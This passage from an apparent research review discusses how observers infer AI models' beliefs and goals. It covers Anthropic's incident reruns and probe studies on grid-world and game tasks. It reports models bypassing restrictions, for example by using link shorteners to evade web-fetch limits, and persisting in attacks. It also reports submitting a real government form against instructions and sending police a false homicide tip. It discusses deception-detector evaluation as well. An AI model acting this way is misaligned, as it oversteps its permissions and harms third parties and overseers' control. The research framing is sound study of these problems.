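Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. Interpreting evidence this way breaks an assumption of the Bayesian models described earlier, in which an agent's beliefs follow from what it sees and its goals affect only what it does next. If a goal also shapes the agent's beliefs, correcting one false belief may just lead the agent to adopt another that lets it continue.

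An unreleased research model behaved more as if it sincerely held a false belief, although Anthropic also found its reasoning biased. In the incident, it stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns from that point, and in none when the researchers made the company look fictional. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

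The researchers also allowed this model to abandon a task that had become impossible. When they reran it from the point where its original target went offline, it always gave up within four turns. Part of its persistence therefore came from having no permitted way to stop. An observer who assumed it had always been allowed to stop would have overestimated the strength of its goal of finishing.

One test suggested earlier for models that lose track of their instructions is to repeat an instruction just before the critical step. In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. The model may have lost track of the limits, or its own recent actions may have come to influence it more than the limits did.

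All these reruns began partway through an incident, so the models may have been continuing a pattern already in the record. In the longer reruns, other Claude models simulated the outside systems. The comparisons between edits are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### Smaller incidents with different causes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious incidents. In some, models got round a restriction, for example by using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

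Other cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because of a false belief about the environment's dynamics. It expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or after it accidentally closed the copy.

Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the record, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

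The revision of the July account is a reason to test such explanations before accepting them. For the repeated submissions, investigators could build a harmless copy of the form and label the button as final. If Haiku had expected a confirmation page, it should now stop before pressing the button. If it still presses the button, the mistaken expectation doesn't fully explain its behaviour. For the false tip, investigators could state on the form that it is live and that officers will act on any tip, without forbidding the model to submit it. A model that was only producing example content would then have a reason to stop, while one that was trying to mislead the police would not. Adding a rule against submitting forms would be a less useful test, because a model might obey it in either case.

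## Measuring beliefs and preferences inside a language model

Anthropic's reruns showed how changes to the text altered its models' behaviour, but the researchers still had to infer the models' beliefs from what the models wrote and did. Researchers who have a copy of a model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These could help them choose between explanations in some of the earlier cases where several fit the behaviour equally well. If the agent in the two-door example were a language model, and the observer could tell from its activations where it believed the apple was, the observer could distinguish a wish for the banana from a mistake about the apple's location.

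The usual tool is a probe, a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some fact from the language model's activations. If the probe also predicts the fact correctly in new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

### A grid with a key and a door

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with a form of inverse planning to study why a language model makes poor moves. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. It had no record of earlier steps. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 journeys.

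The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning, just before the model chose. They also made the model choose without reasoning, to get an action to compare with the first recording. Separate probes predicted the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined the three predictions into a probability for each of the 142 possible states and treated these probabilities as the model's belief b(s).

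On states left out of the probes' training data, predictions about the key and the door were always correct before the model reasoned and correct about 89% of the time afterwards. The position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Its top prediction was within one step of the true cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

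The researchers then inferred the value g that the model assigned to each state. They assumed that the model chooses between actions by applying the softmax rule, with β set to 1, to the values of the states they lead to. They represented g as a weighted sum of the activations recorded in a state, and chose the weights that made the model's actual moves most probable.

### Splitting the regret

Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. The expected regret of an action is how far it falls short of the best action in each possible state, averaged over the belief:

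Δ = Σ b(s) × [max v(s, a′) − v(s, a)]

Okcu and colleagues split this into two parts:

R = max Σ b(s) v(s, a′) − Σ b(s) v(s, a)

I = Σ b(s) max v(s, a′) − max Σ b(s) v(s, a′)

Each maximum is over the available actions a′. R, the belief-action gap, is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its belief. I, the value of perfect state information, is what it could gain by learning the true state before choosing. The value of the best action under the belief appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so it cancels and R + I = Δ.

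Suppose the probes suggest that an agent is probably in cell A but may be in cell B, and it can go up or right. These values are invented:

| Possible position | Probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.7 | 5 | 1 |
| Cell B | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected value | | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The agent goes right, which is worth 1.9 on average. Going up is worth 4.1, so R is 4.1 − 1.9 = 2.2. An agent that knew its position would go up from A and right from B, which is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 on average. The value of I is therefore 4.7 − 4.1 = 0.6, and the expected regret is 2.2 + 0.6 = 2.8. If the agent had gone up, R would have been zero, but the value of I would still have been 0.6 because it does not depend on the action.

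Separating the two parts matters because a comparison with an all-knowing agent doesn't distinguish not knowing something from knowing it and failing to act on it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) avoids this problem in business tasks by comparing a language model with a reference agent that has only the information the model has.

Neither R nor I detects a confident false belief. If an agent in B is sure it is in A and goes up, both are zero even though going right would have been better. To find the mistake, the observer has to compare the decoded belief with the agent's real position. A missing goal might not raise R either, because the fitted values may reflect the unusual goal.

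### How reasoning changed the gap

The table gives the averages for all decisions, and for the 762 decisions in states the probes had not seen in training.

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

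With β at 1, an agent following the softmax rule would choose the better of two actions about 1.6 times as often as the other if they differed by 0.467, and about 1.3 times as often if they differed by 0.268.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that after reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become less precise. The benefit of reasoning therefore did not seem to come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

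But R can also fall because the decoded belief has become less precise. Suppose that in the example above the agent still goes right and the values stay the same, but the probe now gives A and B equal probabilities. Going up is then worth 3.5 on average and going right 2.5, so R falls from 2.2 to 1 while I rises from 0.6 to 1. The study found the same pattern, and some of it may arise only because the position is harder to read from the activations after reasoning. Restricting the analysis to decisions where every probe gave the right answer does not solve this, because the decoded beliefs became more spread out in those decisions too. A better check would be to calculate the regret at the agent's real position, which the researchers knew.

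The fitted values are a more serious weakness, because the researchers inferred them from the same actions they were trying to explain. A flexible enough value model can treat every mistake as a preference and make R too small, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy agent. A poor fit makes R too large, because any action the value model fails to predict looks like a failure to act on a belief.

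The fit was poor here. On new states, the fitted values predicted 45.2% of the model's actions after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among the four actions. The researchers fitted the values separately for each stage, so R may have fallen partly because the second set described the model's preferences better. R still fell when they tried other settings of β, but this does not address the quality of the fit.

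The method can work well when behaviour is orderly. In a separate test with four rooms, the researchers used the same activations but fitted values to the moves of a perfect planner. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. This suggests that the value model was flexible enough for the task, and that the language model's own moves were less orderly than the planner's. The result is weaker evidence that the language model knew the best route, because the fit could have learned which places were closer to the goal from the perfect moves, and used the activations only to identify where the agent was.

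One alternative is to estimate preferences and decision errors together, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does for models playing games. The estimated preferences then reflect uncertainty about the errors. The observer still has to specify which kinds of error are possible.

### Changes of mind without changes of belief

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's decisions formed by stopping it at many points in its reasoning and making it choose an action. Its preferred action changed six times on average before settling, which typically happened about halfway through the reasoning.

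If false beliefs about the grid caused the poor choices, changes in the model's preferred action should often coincide with changes in those beliefs. For 46 decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether there was a wall on each side of it, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The researchers also describe three decisions in which the model correctly reported a wall and then tried to walk into it.

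This is good evidence that mistakes about these six facts did not cause most of the changes. It is weaker evidence about false beliefs in general, because none of the questions asked which route was shorter. A model that miscounted the steps along two routes would change its preference without changing any of these answers. That would be a limit of planning rather than a failure to act on its knowledge. The answers were still relevant, since including them helped to predict when the preferred action would soon get worse.

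Careless measurement can also create apparent gaps between what a model concludes and what it does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that two models seemed to contradict their own conclusions in 26.4% and 22.0% of decisions when software searched their free text for the conclusion. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The software had often picked up an action the model only mentioned in passing.

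### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in a decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. In the grid task, the prompt contains the whole grid, so the activations must contain some information about the state. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore treats it as essential for such a study to compare the probe's results with what can be reconstructed from the input alone.

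*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing some activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can alter its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Amnesic probing, one such method, removes the information a probe relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that results from this method show a probe's performance need not match the information's importance to the task.

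Okcu and colleagues compared edits to the activations with edits to the written reasoning. When they gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, the action that went with the reasoning was assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that went with the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was correct could also redirect it. This worked every time when the model's probability for the action it would eventually have taken was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

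They changed the activations at a point near the end of the reasoning where a probe could predict how settled the model's decision was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations of the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) with those from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

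As the researchers acknowledge, the failed edits do not show that the model ignored this information. They had no direction known to work in this model, so the editing method may have been at fault. The probe also measured how decided the model was rather than which action it favoured. The successful text edits are also hard to interpret. A sentence that names the correct move can work as a suggestion, so these edits show that the written reasoning influences the choice, but not whether they changed the model's beliefs or its preferences.

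Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure. A large R may come from a misread belief, badly estimated values, a limit on planning or a failure to use a belief.

### Poor moves on a decoded map

If a model represents the grid wrongly, a poor move may still make sense given that representation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They judged the model's moves relative to what it seemed to represent about its surroundings, whereas Everitt and colleagues had judged models relative to their separate skills.

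They first studied only the model's behaviour, using grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 with different numbers of walls. The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid had a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of journeys, and 75% of its poor moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could amount to an unlisted goal of collecting keys or a false belief that the key was needed, and the moves are consistent with either.

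They then trained a probe to predict what was in each cell from the activations, and combined its predictions into what they call a cognitive map. The maps were right about roughly 70% of cells and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but they often missed walls. The researchers worked out the best moves on each map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

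On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were poor in the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the map. This share ranged from 37.4% in the most crowded grids to 88.4% in those with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

When a decoded map is wrong, the error may come from the probe rather than the model. Across the grid sizes, the model's moves matched the real grid about 87% of the time and the decoded maps 82.5% of the time. If the maps accurately recorded the model's beliefs, we would expect the reverse. Depending on grid size, between 61.1% and 86.6% of the moves that looked poor on the decoded map were optimal in the real grid. In many of those cases, the model probably had better information than the probe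 recovered.

Some matches would also occur by chance, because open grids often have two equally good moves out of four. The researchers could estimate how many by pairing each poor move with a map that had similar errors but came from a different decision. Moves matched better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as optimal, much like choosing an agent's beliefs after seeing what it did.

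Editing the activations gave inconclusive results. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid, then transferred activations from one version to the other. Changing a single layer never altered the chosen action in 456 attempts, while changing all the layers always did. The information that guides the model may therefore be spread across layers.

### Beliefs when the goal is given

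An observer doesn't need to infer a model's values from its actions if the task specifies what each outcome is worth. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three language models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. They gave each model the points for every outcome and instructions to maximise its own score. They then used a probe to estimate the model's belief about the opponent's probabilities and calculated the best reply to that belief.

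In about 95% of games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play. Not all of these losses were small. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. Part of the reason was that the models strongly favoured the action labelled "A". They still favoured "A" when the researchers swapped the labels, which no belief about the opponent or desire for points would explain.

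This is stronger evidence than the grid study that the model failed to use information, because the values did not come from the model's choices. It still does not show that the model had formed the belief the probe recovered. The opponent's probabilities are close to a simple count of past actions, and a predictor using only the history in the prompt did almost as well as the probe. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

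For capable models, behaviour alone can sometimes reveal a consistent belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about cases such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, often specifying how bad each mistake would be or what a bet would pay. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then predicted the other answers from that number.

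For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often responded differently to equivalent descriptions of the same decision. An observer may therefore learn a lot about a capable model's beliefs by asking it, at least when the model has no reason to mislead and the observer can specify the decision rule.

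### When the goal is unknown too

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. We can often guess an animal's desires, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. Investigators looking for deception in a language model are usually uncertain about both its desires and its beliefs, so the same actions fit many combinations of the two.

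Probes have the same problem. In the grid, researchers could train a probe on the agent's real position. But to train one to detect strategic deception, they need examples labelled as attempts to create a false belief, and they can't label those correctly without knowing what the model believed and wanted. If the labels are wrong, the probe may learn to detect something else, such as fiction.

Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model plays a secret agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. It may have been playing a part without intending to deceive anyone.

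A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction nearly always got it to stop acting as a secret agent. The researchers think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false statement was not a lie. An investigator who assumed that the model still held its usual belief would then wrongly label the statement as deception and train the probe on that label.

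Smith and colleagues do not think beliefs are meaningless or impossible to study. They recommend testing how a model behaves in closely related situations, and suggest that models that take actions may be easier to interpret than models that only produce text, because their actions can contradict their statements. They also doubt that there is always an exact belief to find. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe it is there without having a definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.
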